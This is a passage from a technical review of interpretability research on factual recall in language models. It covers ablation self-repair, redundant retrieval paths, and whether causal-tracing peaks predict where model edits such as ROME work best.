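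Qwen3's shift is harder to dismiss as chance. Layer 8's effect was 0.14 larger than layer 14's before tuning and 0.31 smaller afterwards, a swing of about 0.44. With 48 and 41 prompts, that swing would be within two standard errors only if the difference between the layers had a standard deviation of about 1 across prompts, which is as large as the entire lost probability. So wide a spread would be implausible if every effect lay between 0 and 1.

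The average effect at layer 14 was above 1, so some prompts must have had effects larger than that. Kwon and colleagues kept any prompt where noise lowered the answer's probability by more than one percentage point, and a small loss can produce a huge ratio. Suppose that noise lowers an answer's probability by 1.1 points and restoring layer 14 raises it by 14 points. The effect is then 14/1.1, or about 12.7. Averaged over 41 prompts, this one prompt would add 0.31, which is layer 14's entire lead after tuning. The tuned and base models also had different numbers of usable prompts, so the two averages can't cover exactly the same facts. Tuning may well have changed how Qwen3 processes facts, but the averages alone don't establish it.

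More prompts help only if they are independent. Wang and colleagues repeated their 200 rules to get 1,000 samples of each form, which adds no information about other rules. The exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL came from only 191 facts, each in about seven wordings on average. Saynova and colleagues reported 95% confidence intervals, but these could be too narrow by a factor of up to about 2.3 if they treat all 1,000 traced prompts as independent. The true factor depends on how similar the traces of one fact are across its wordings.

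Researchers could measure the uncertainty of a peak by resampling. They would draw facts at random from their sample with replacement, keeping all wordings of a fact together, then find the layer where the new average peaks. If that layer varied by only two or three over many repetitions, the average peak would be stable. Individual facts could still peak almost anywhere, because a larger sample makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce the differences between facts.

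## Redundant pathways and self-repair

When researchers ablate a component, later components may change their behavior in ways that partly restore the output. Researchers call this self-repair. It makes the measured effect of the ablation too small, and testing more prompts won't correct this error.

### What ablating two components reveals

Suppose component A adds 3 to the logit of "Seattle". Component B adds nothing while A is working, but adds 2 when A is missing. Ablating A lowers the logit by only 1, even though A had supplied all 3. Ablating B alone has no effect, so B looks irrelevant. Ablating both lowers the logit by 3, although the separate effects add up to only 1.

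B is a backup in this example. Another component might do the same work whether or not A is there, or it might work against A. These are the changes in the logit of "Seattle" if A adds 3 in each case:

| What B does | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always adds 2 | −3 | −2 | −5 |
| Adds 2 only when A is missing (backup) | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Subtracts 2 only while A is working (counterweight) | −1 | +2 | −1 |

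If B always adds 2, the effects of ablating A and B separately add up to the effect of ablating them together. A backup and a counterweight both make A appear to contribute only 1. A backup gives the model a second source for "Seattle", whereas a counterweight only opposes A, and ablating A removes that opposition too. So a smaller loss than expected from ablating one component doesn't by itself show that the model can retrieve the fact in two ways. Ablating A and B together distinguishes the two cases, because the loss is 3 with a backup and 1 with a counterweight.

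### How much language models repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, using 1,209 factual prompts. For each attention and MLP layer, they compared two measures at the prompt's last token. The first was the layer's direct effect, or what its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, excluding any effect through later layers. The second was the change in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with outputs from other prompts.

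Without self-repair, an ablation should usually do at least as much damage as the direct effect suggests, because it can also remove information that later layers use. For most prompts and layers in Chinchilla, it did less damage than the direct effect suggested. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers also compensated, because they lowered the top answer's logit less than they did in the intact model. These are the two patterns in the table, a component that takes over and a component that stops opposing.

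In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer there contributed 3 logits, ablating it would lower the final logit by only 0.9. Attention layers accounted for more of the response to early ablations. When the researchers ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLP layers that lowered the logit less than they had before the ablation.

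Earlier researchers had found backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, had produced them. Chinchilla also shows self-repair, but DeepMind trained it without dropout, so self-repair must have another cause, at least in that model.

These measurements don't cover the MLP layers at the last subject token, where factual traces peak. The model computes its prediction from the last token of the prompt, so these layers have no direct effect on the answer's logit, however important they are. Comparing direct effects therefore can't show whether the model compensates when they are ablated.

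Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They studied models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 7B, and measured

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

In the backup example, this is −1 − (−3) = 2. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but it was rarely complete and varied widely from token to token. Ablating the same head could trigger almost no repair on one token and so much on another that the prediction improved. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the effect hardly predicted how much damage an ablation would do.

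Part of the repair came from normalization, which doesn't involve any component taking over. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final hidden state by a factor *S* that is proportional to the length of the vector. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller factor *S′*, and everything that remains grows. If no later layer responds, the change in the logit is

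$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15 before ablation, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.30 and removing the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, less than half of what the head contributed.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this figure as rough. Rescaling also depends on how the head is ablated. They tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it had the largest direct effects. *S*/*S′* was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when they resampled the head's output, 99% when they replaced it with its mean, and 100% when they set it to zero.

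Individual neurons can also have a large effect on self-repair. The researchers ablated a late attention head in Llama 7B and looked at the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer. In more than 40% of cases, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. Many such neurons lowered the right answer's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. The neurons most important for repair varied from token to token. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens.

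### Whether backups switch on

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had thought unlikely. According to Ahmad et al., later components always respond to an earlier component in fixed proportion, so ablating that component doesn't switch anything on and only makes the existing response visible.

A full ablation can't test this, because it compares only two states, with and without the component. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the signal. They gave four models with seven to nine billion weights pairs of statements that differed only in whether they were true, and asked the models to answer "True" or "False". In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of its preference for the right answer. They then set these neurons to values between their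 activations on the true statement and on the false one.

On their scale, λ = 1 is the normal value, λ = 0 is halfway between the two statements, and λ = −1 is the value from the opposite statement. If a later component responds in fixed proportion, its contribution to the verdict should follow a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=b+\gamma\lambda$$

A component is a counterweight if its slope, γ, is negative. The contribution of a backup that switches on at some threshold would instead stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 later components the researchers tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two other values fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

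A component that responds linearly to a signal can look exactly like a backup to a researcher who only ablates the signal. If the component contributes 2 − 2λ, where λ is the signal's strength, it contributes 0 in the normal run (λ = 1) and 2 when the signal is gone (λ = 0). These values match the backup in the first example, so the component seems to switch on, although the way it works never changes.

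The study therefore challenges the usual explanation of self-repair, but the warning about ablation still holds, because under either explanation the loss after an ablation is smaller than the component's direct contribution. The evidence for a single explanation is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It comes mostly from true-or-false verdicts, and the researchers picked later components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. They also tested the name task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach responded in fixed proportion, and all seven were counterweights. Neither task requires the model to supply a missing fact, such as the city where a landmark stands.

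### Finding backups with a second ablation

If a backup is completely dormant, nothing about it in the intact model need distinguish it from an irrelevant component. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves this for a class of measures that includes a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. The method proposed in the paper ablates every candidate twice, once with the main components in place and once without them:

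$$\text{score}(u)=\text{effect of ablating } u \text{ without the main components}-\text{effect with them}$$

Suppose A is the main component and the effect is the size of the change in the logit. In the three cases above, the backup then scores 2 − 0 = 2, the component that always adds 2 scores 2 − 2 = 0, and the counterweight scores 0 − 2 = −2. The paper's measure covers changes in the probabilities of all tokens, but it sorts the three cases the same way.

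The main test was the name task in GPT-2 small, for which earlier researchers had identified three name mover heads and eight backups. Ablating the three name movers lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57. Among the remaining 141 heads, the method ranked a backup above a non-backup in 94% of comparisons, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead ablated other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the 94% fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing. The method's ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

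With only eight backups to find, a small share of wrong rankings still puts many other heads near the top of the candidate list. The method's average precision was 0.56 (a perfect ranking would score 1). Researchers also need to know the main components before they can use the method. Earlier research identified them for the name task, but for most facts researchers would first have to find them using the same methods whose reliability is in question.

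### Several paths to one fact

The studies of self-repair mostly measured what happens at the last token. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg instead study how a model processes the subject. They ask which layers must operate on "Angela Merkel" before the model can complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". They call such a set a computation path.

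The researchers first find where the path can end. They take the hidden states at the subject's tokens after some layer ℓ and copy them into every later layer:

$$h_{\text{subject}}^{(\ell+k)}\leftarrow h_{\text{subject}}^{(\ell)}\qquad\text{for every } k>0$$

This operation is called "lock" because it stops the subject's states from changing any further. The model processes the other tokens as usual, and they can still attend to the locked states. The path ends at the earliest layer where the subject's states can be locked and the model still gives the right answer.

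The second operation, "isolate", tests whether the model can skip layers before that point. It needs another prompt with a similar subject and a different answer, such as Bill Gates and "English". Suppose the researchers want to test a path that consists only of layers 4 and 8. The layers then receive these inputs at the subject's tokens:

| Layers | Input at the subject's tokens |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Hidden states from the Bill Gates prompt |
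| 4 | The original embeddings of "Angela Merkel" |
| 5–7 | Hidden states from the Bill Gates prompt |
| 8 | The output of layer 4 |

If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name. Any information that other tokens read from those layers would have been about Gates.

A model with 32 layers has more than four billion possible sets of layers, so the researchers can't test them all for every fact. They use a greedy search, which takes the largest jump that works at each step and never revisits earlier choices. In their example, jumping from the embeddings to layer 5 made the model answer "English", but jumping to layer 4 worked. From layer 4, the search could jump to layer 8.

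The search for a second path repeats the first search without requiring it to end in the same place. Both searches were run on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model that the model completed correctly. The second search found an alternative path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen.

| Model and path | Mean length | Mean final layer | Mean final layer without the other subject's states |
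|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, primary | 5.91 | 4.61 | 4.65 |
| Llama, alternative | 9.47 | 13.93 | 17.73 |
| Qwen, primary | 7.97 | 7.97 | 8.02 |
| Qwen, alternative | 10.47 | 18.06 | 20.87 |

The path lengths include the embeddings as a step, so Llama's primary paths use about five layers on average. This is good evidence against the idea that a single layer retrieves each fact. The claim that paths are non-contiguous holds better for Qwen than for Llama. In Qwen, 78.6% of primary paths skip at least one layer, but in Llama only 33.1% do, so most of Llama's paths are an unbroken run of early layers.

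The last column comes from a check on the method. The states from the Bill Gates prompt might themselves change which path the search finds, so the researchers repeated the search without them. They gave the skipped layers the latest state from the path instead. The average lengths hardly changed, but Llama's alternative paths now ended almost four layers later. Hochman and colleagues suggest that conflicting information about Gates forces the model to compute Merkel's language earlier. If so, the number of steps tells us something about the fact, but the location of the later steps depends heavily on the experiment. (The primary paths had little room to move, because the search still required them to end by the layer that the lock had identified.)

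Further tests suggest that a path works as a whole. The researchers gave the subject's finished state only to the layers after the end of the path and gave earlier layers the other subject's states. Llama then failed on 44.5% of the facts and Qwen on 56.1%. In these cases the other tokens apparently also needed information from the subject at an earlier stage, so restoring one state late in the path would not bring back the answer.

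Hochman and colleagues also combined the beginning of a primary path with the end of an alternative one. This produced at least one further working path for about a third of the facts in each model. A greedy search takes the largest jump at every step, so it can miss other paths too. For example, it might jump to layer 4 and miss a path that goes through layers 2 and 9. They therefore treat their results as a lower limit on redundancy.

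### Whether the model uses the other path

An intervention can show that an alternative path works, but not that the model uses it. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the deeper paths might just be remnants of training. Their lock experiment gives some reason to doubt that the model uses these paths. If Llama still answers correctly when the subject's states stop changing after layer 4 or 5, it doesn't need later layers to process the subject in that run. Those layers might add to the right answer's logit, act as a backup or do nothing for the fact. The tests measure only whether the answer stays the same, so they can't distinguish these possibilities. Ablating the layers of each path separately and then together would be more informative.

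It is also unclear what a path retrieves. Nief and colleagues found that newer models can retrieve facts at the last token, and the lock doesn't stop MLP layers from operating there. The subject's state at the end of a path may therefore contain "German", or it may only identify Merkel well enough for layers at the last token to produce "German". In the second case, two paths would be two ways of recognising Merkel rather than two stored copies of the fact.

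A model can have two working routes to an answer without one being a backup for the other. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) used four models with seven to eight billion weights to study facts that change over time. For the prompt "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", the right answer is Real Madrid, but for 2020 it is Juventus. The year can influence the answer by two routes. Information about it can reach the last token directly or pass through the subject's tokens first.

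Niwa and colleagues blocked attention to the year so that only one route, both or neither could operate. They measured how much each arrangement raised the logit of the right answer relative to that of the answer for another year. In three of the models, the separate gains added up to within 5% of the joint gain. In the fourth, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on text from R1, the sum fell 7% short. For 73% to 82% of the prompts where at least one route helped, both did. The two routes therefore behave much like the components in the first row of the earlier table, which contribute whether or not the other is present.

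The researchers then tested directly for self-repair. They ran the prompt with the wrong year but gave the last token the signal it would normally read from the right year. The last token's MLP layers used this signal to partly recover the right answer, scoring 0.37 to 0.49 on a scale where 1 is full recovery. The researchers then weakened the other route by replacing the subject's states with states that carried no information about the year. Recovery through the MLP layers rose by 0.17 to 0.30, as if the direct route had become stronger to compensate.

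But the same replacement raised the recovery by about the same amount when the researchers didn't supply the signal. This was presumably because it removed information about the wrong year. After they subtracted this control, the changes were close to zero:

| Model | Change in the direct route | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.015 | −0.031 to 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.045 | −0.103 to 0.003 |
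| Ministral 8B | 0.010 | −0.012 to 0.033 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.004 | −0.052 to 0.092 |

The intervals are consistent with a small amount of compensation, especially in the DeepSeek model, but without the control, the experiment would have seemed to show substantial self-repair. The experiment tested how a model uses the year, not which layers process the subject, so its results don't contradict the finding that alternative paths exist. Hochman and colleagues report no comparable test of whether weakening a primary path makes the alternative one contribute more.

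### Answers that several components add up to

A model can also produce an answer by combining contributions from several components, none of which has a backup or supplies the whole answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found this pattern in Pythia 2.8B with prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured what attention heads and MLP layers add directly to the logits at the last token, and split each head's contribution into the part that comes from the subject and the part that comes from the relation.

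Some heads read mainly from the subject and promote facts about the Colosseum, such as "Rome" and "Italy". They do this even if the prompt asks for something else. For instance, a head promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan when the prompt asks for his country. Others read mainly from the relation and promote many countries, whichever building the prompt mentions. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers at the last token mostly promote answers of the right type. These made-up numbers show how the contributions can combine:

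| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that read the subject | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Heads that read the relation | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Italy scores higher than both alternatives only when the outputs of the two groups are added together. A patching experiment that replaces the Colosseum with the Eiffel Tower would mostly miss the heads that read the relation, because these heads promote the same countries in both runs.

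Whether such components look necessary depends on the metric. Chughtai and colleagues give the example of a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the score if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The model answers "true" if the total is positive, so it accepts 6, which scores 0.5, and rejects 4 and 9, which both score −0.5. Removing either part lowers the score for 6 to −0.5. Both parts are therefore necessary when the metric is accuracy, even though each adds 1 to the score regardless of the other.

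The researchers wrote a small dataset of prompts by hand and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten. They found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models, but studied these only briefly. In larger models, early results suggested that heads reading the relation may depend more on the subject. The study covers the stage after the one shown in causal traces of the subject. It describes how heads at the last token use facts about the Colosseum that earlier MLP layers have already added to the subject's hidden state.

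### Searching for sets of components

If components can replace, oppose or add to one another, researchers need to ablate or patch them in groups, but there are too many groups to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and there are about 10¹⁹ ways to choose 14 of them. One shortcut is to test each head alone and take the 14 with the largest effects, but this misses any backup head that is dormant in the intact model. A greedy search adds one head at a time and measures each new head together with those already chosen. It can find a backup head once it has chosen the main one, but it has to measure all the remaining heads again at every step.

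Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, replace the search with an optimization. They give each component *i* a number *m* between 0 and 1 and mix its normal output with its output from a corrupted run:

$$\bar h_i=(1-m_i)\,h_i+m_i\,h'_i$$

The method adjusts all these numbers at once by gradient descent to make the joint effect as large as possible. A penalty gradually pushes the numbers towards 0 or 1 and shrinks the set of components. The method stops when the set is as small as the researcher wants.

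On a test of gender bias in GPT-2 medium, the method was 229 times as fast as the greedy search. With a tenth of the attention heads, it reached an effect of 0.203, compared with 0.208 for the greedy search and 0.191 for the heads with the largest individual effects. Its advantage over testing heads separately was small in this case.

Yan and colleagues compared the heads that each method chose in GPT-2 small when limited to a fifth of them. The optimized set and the set of heads with the largest separate effects shared only 44% of their combined members, but their joint effects were nearly the same, at 0.115 and 0.111. A set with a large effect may therefore be one of many, so finding it doesn't show that the model depends on those particular heads. When the researchers searched for MLP neurons in GPT-2 medium, the optimization favoured the first layer and the separate tests favoured later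 layers, so the apparent location depended on the search method.

Most of these experiments concern gender bias. Yan and colleagues studied facts, using CounterFact prompts to search over MLP neurons in DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2. They replaced neuron outputs with values from a run with noise added to the embeddings, and looked for the set of neurons whose replacement most lowered the probability of the right answer. The optimized sets lowered it more than the neurons with the largest individual effects did. But damage to the model's general ability to process text would also lower that probability. To show that such a set holds particular facts, researchers would have to check that the model can still complete other prompts without it.

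## Tracing peaks compared with the layers where edits work

Model editing can also test localization claims. If causal tracing locates where a model stores a fact, editing that fact should work best there.

### Two versions of the assumption

This assumption can be about averages or about individual facts. Suppose the average trace over many facts peaks at layer 6, but the trace for the Space Needle's location peaks at layer 20. If the assumption holds for averages, layer 6 should be the best single layer for editing facts in general. If it also holds for individual facts, layer 20 should be the best layer for editing the Space Needle's location.

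Meng and colleagues tested only whether the peaks of average traces match the layers where edits work best. They used ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL, and edits generalized best at the last subject token in layer 18, close to the average traces' peaks at layers 15 and 17. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalized poorly, affected other subjects, or both.

The agreement between tracing peaks and the layers where edits work supports the choice of a general region to edit. It doesn't show that a fact's own trace helps determine how to edit that fact, because two smooth curves that are both highest in the middle of a network will roughly agree either way. Using individual traces to choose edit layers is also harder, because peaks vary widely between facts and, as *KnowledgeDebugger* points out, the choice is ambiguous when a peak moves after the prompt is reworded.

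### A test on 652 facts

Hase and colleagues tested the version about individual facts in GPT-J. They took about a tenth of the CounterFact dataset and kept the 652 facts for which the right answer appeared in the first 36 tokens the model generated. They used ROME to replace each right answer with a false one, editing one layer at a time. They tried nine of the model's 28 layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28.

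For each fact and layer, they compared two numbers. The first was the fractional tracing effect, or the share of the lost probability that restoring MLP outputs around that layer brought back. The second was the rewrite score, which measures how far the edit raised the probability of the new answer *o*\*, as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{P_{\text{edited}}(o^*)-P_{\text{original}}(o^*)}{1-P_{\text{original}}(o^*)}$$

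If an edit raises the new answer from 2% to 90%, for example, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and how well it could be edited was −0.13. It should have been positive if tracing showed where to edit. With 652 facts, a correlation of that size is unlikely to be chance, but it accounts for less than 2% of the variation in editing success. It also shrank to −0.006 when the researchers used Meng and colleagues' original measures, which don't rescale the probabilities, and at most other layers it was near zero. The negative correlation is therefore probably unimportant, but there is no evidence of the expected positive one.

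Hase and colleagues also combined all the layers in a regression. For fact *i* edited at layer ℓ, with tracing effect *T*, the fullest version was

$$\text{score}_{i,\ell}=a_\ell+b_\ell\,T_{i,\ell}+\text{error}$$

The regression gives each layer its own average level, *a*, and its own slope, *b*. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this by about 0.1 percentage points, to 94.8%. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%.

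In the full regression, the layer term *a* accounts for any agreement between the average trace and the average success of edits, so the extra 0.1 points measure only what individual traces add. They don't show that average traces are useless for choosing a layer.

### Making the edit more like the trace

Causal tracing restores the right answer in a noisy run, which is quite different from replacing a true answer with a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems, most of them closer to tracing in some respect. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and the right answer is "Spain".

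They used four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT (which spreads the change over five layers), and ordinary fine-tuning of either one layer or five, with a limit on how far each weight could move. This table shows the most that tracing added to the variance explained by the layer, for any of the four methods:

| Editing problem | Prompt | Aim of the edit | Largest gain from tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Clean | Raise a false answer, such as "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
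| Tracing Reversal | Clean | Raise the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Clean | Lower "Spain" | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Clean | Raise "Spain" | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | Noisy | Raise "Spain" | 3.2 points |

The traces hardly helped to predict which edits would succeed at Fact Erasure. This is perhaps the most surprising result, because one might expect removing an old answer to depend on where the model keeps it, even if a new answer could fit in many places.

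Fact Forcing is the closest match to causal tracing, since it uses the same noisy prompt and tries to raise the probability of the right answer. Hase and colleagues concluded by elimination that the noisy prompt strengthened the relationship between tracing results and edit success. The relationship changed little when they changed the target answer on clean prompts, or when they lowered the probability of the right answer instead of raising it.

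Even in Fact Forcing, the gain was only 2.7 points for fine-tuning one layer and 3.2 for fine-tuning five, and it was negligible for ROME (0.3) and MEMIT (0.9). With fine-tuning, the tracing effect alone explained about 10% of the variance, but the layer already accounted for most of that, because layers with larger average effects were also better places to edit.

Tracing restores the output a layer produced in the clean run, whereas an edit can make the layer produce any output that raises the probability of the right answer. A layer that normally contributes little to a fact may therefore still be a good place to insert it.

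The remaining three points may not all be due to location either. Some noisy prompts may be easy to repair by any method at any layer. Facts with such prompts would have large tracing effects and high editing scores throughout the network, and the regression had no per-fact term to remove this influence. Hase and colleagues conclude that even for Fact Forcing, it is better to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

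### Whether there was anything left to predict

An obvious objection to the main result is that no measurement could predict the success of edits very well if nearly all of them succeed. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. The researchers had tuned the editing methods to keep scores at layer 6 from exceeding 99%, since higher scores were easy to reach.

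The objection also changes the meaning of the 94.7%. Predictions from the tracing effect alone had a typical error of 0.315, which implies that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32 overall. Averages between 0.96 and 1 can't produce that much variation. The last layer has to account for nearly all of it, and a rough calculation shows how low its average must be. If one layer in nine scores *d* below the rest, it adds this much variance:

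$$\tfrac{1}{9}\cdot\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot d^2$$

The choice of layer explained a variance of about 0.095. If the other eight layers had about the same average score, the average for layer 28, GPT-J's last layer, must have been about 0.98 lower, so ROME must have failed almost completely there. The finding that the choice of layer explains 94.7% of the variance therefore mostly reflects this failure, and the regression gives little information about how the other eight layers compare.

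But rewrite scores are only one measure of success. Hase and colleagues also calculated a paraphrase score, which applies the same formula to other wordings of the prompt, and a neighborhood score, which is 1 if the edit leaves similar subjects alone (an edit to Paris should not change Marseille). An overall score averages all three. For ROME and Error Injection, the regressions gave these results:

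| Score | Explained by layer alone | Added by tracing | Share of the remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 94.7% | 0.1 points | About 2% |
| Paraphrase | 27.9% | 2.4 points | 3% |
| Neighborhood | 1.1% | 0.5 points | 0.5% |
| Overall | 62.0% | 0.9 points | 2% |

The last column divides the gain from tracing by the variance that the layer left unexplained, so it is a fairer measure when little variance is left. This ratio is small in every row. The objection is weakest for the paraphrase score, because the layer leaves 72% of its variance unexplained and tracing still accounts for only about a thirtieth of that. By the same calculation, tracing accounts for about 9% of the remaining variance in rewrite scores for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, and for less than 4% in all other combinations of problem, method and score.

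Explained variance can increase even when the slope is negative, which is the opposite of the expected direction. The overall score had a somewhat negative relationship with tracing at most layers.

The other robustness checks differ in how well they answer the objection:

- With the other editing methods, the layer explained less of the variance in rewrite scores (between 68% and 78% for Error Injection), but tracing still added at most 0.2 points.
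- On ZSRE, a dataset of questions rather than sentences to complete, scores varied about twice as much within a layer as on CounterFact. The tracing effect alone explained 4.2% of the variance in rewrite scores, and the relationship at individual layers was again near zero.
- In GPT-2 XL, the researchers edited 14 of the 48 layers and found much the same pattern. Tracing again helped most for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where it added about two points.
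- They replaced tracing with an ablation that set the MLP outputs of five layers to zero at the subject tokens. This changes the measure of location but not the measure of editing success, so with rewrite scores it has the same ceiling. The correlations were also near zero with the overall score, which has more room to vary.
- They repeated the regression on the 74 facts whose traces were most concentrated in a few layers. Tracing added 0.2 points. This answers a different objection, that every layer might hold part of every fact, but the ceiling remains.

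The ceiling therefore weakens the headline figures as evidence, but it doesn't show that the assumption about individual facts is right. Both the ceiling and noise in the measurements may still hide a weak relationship. Each trace depends on random noise and on one wording of the prompt, and each paraphrase score averages only a few prompts. If half the variation in each measure were noise, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2. Repeated traces of the same fact would show how much of the missing relationship is due to noise. The experiments also cover only two older models and short English prompts.

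### Fixed layers that work better than traced ones

A more direct test is to edit every fact at every layer and measure how much choosing the best layer for each fact could improve the edits. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) did this with GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B on five datasets. It used R-ROME, a variant of ROME designed to be more stable over a series of edits. Its main measure, rewrite accuracy, is the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model ranks first when given the preceding tokens.

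They compared the best layer for each fact with the best fixed layer, and also selected layers by causal tracing. The differences were largest on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text:

| Model | Best layer for each fact | Best fixed layer | Layer chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.890 | 0.826 | 0.689 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.882 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.930 | 0.854 | 0.682 |

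The first column is an upper limit because it uses the highest of many scores for each fact, which luck can inflate. The best fixed layer still came close to it in most of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset. On ZSRE, GPT-2 XL scored 0.999 with one fixed layer and 1.000 with the best layer for each fact, so even a perfect trace of every fact could hardly have improved these edits. This ceiling effect complicates Hase and colleagues' result, but it is also a practical reason not to trace each fact before editing it.

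Datta and colleagues needed few examples to find a good fixed layer. They chose a layer using about a tenth of each dataset, then tested that layer on the rest. For GPT-2 XL on WikiBio, around 30 facts were enough to identify layer 19, which was also the best layer for the 270 test facts. Layers chosen from one dataset usually worked on others too, with an average loss in rewrite accuracy of about 0.02.

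The gap between 0.826 and 0.689 is weaker evidence against tracing than it looks, because it depends on which traces one uses. Datta and colleagues got an accuracy of 0.819 when they edited WikiBio facts at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL, a layer they had selected with a different dataset. Layer 17 is also the centre of the MLP peak in Meng and colleagues' original traces. Those traces, made with short factual prompts, would therefore have led to a nearly optimal layer. Datta and colleagues' own traces must have pointed to a different layer, perhaps because WikiBio's texts are much longer or because the sample was small.

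Tracing also did better on the other datasets. For GPT-2 XL, edits at the layers it picked scored about three to five points below edits at the best fixed layer on ZSRE, CounterFact and WikiRecent. The best fixed layers for rewriting were between 15 and 19 on all five datasets, which fits the original tracing peak well. So in this model, the version of the assumption about averages holds if it refers to a broad region of layers.

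### Tracing compared with chance

Beating a random choice is a lower standard. Datta and colleagues tested this only on ZSRE, using the average of three randomly chosen layers:

| Model | Original wording: traced | Original wording: random | Rephrased: traced | Rephrased: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.967 | 0.854 | 0.747 | 0.592 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.886 | 0.812 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.858 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.769 |

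Layers chosen by tracing scored higher overall than random layers in all three models, but random layers did better on rephrased prompts in Gemma 3. On the original wording, tracing's advantage was 11 points in GPT-2 XL and almost nothing in Llama 2. The random average also came from only three layers, so a single layer near the end of the network, where edits may fail, would lower it sharply. Some of tracing's advantage could therefore come from avoiding the worst layers, which is easier than finding the best one.

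Datta and colleagues propose a different way to choose a layer, which uses gradients instead of patching. For each fact, they calculate how a small change in a layer's weights would affect the model's loss on the old answer and on the new one. This gives two gradient vectors, and the layer's score is the sum of their inner products over a set of facts:

$$\text{score}(\ell)=\sum_i g_{i,\ell}^{\text{old}}\cdot g_{i,\ell}^{\text{new}}$$

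A high score requires large gradients that point in similar directions. The researchers show that, at least for small changes, a higher score guarantees that a smaller change to the weights can reduce the loss on the new answer. Unlike a causal trace, the calculation includes the new answer, so it is closer to what an editor needs to know.

For GPT-2 XL on WikiBio, this method chose a layer where edits had a rewrite accuracy of 0.748, better than tracing's 0.689 but well below the 0.826 at layer 19. Its main advantage is that it was about 30 to 60 times as fast as editing at every layer, whereas tracing sometimes took as long as that full search.

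### The best layer depends on the goal

The best layer for editing also depends on how success is measured. For GPT-2 XL on WikiBio, Datta and colleagues found the highest rewrite accuracy at layer 19, the most fluent text at layer 6, and the least disturbance to other facts at layer 47, the last layer. Layer 37 had the best average across the three measures. Editing the last layer probably disturbs other facts least because edits there have little effect overall.

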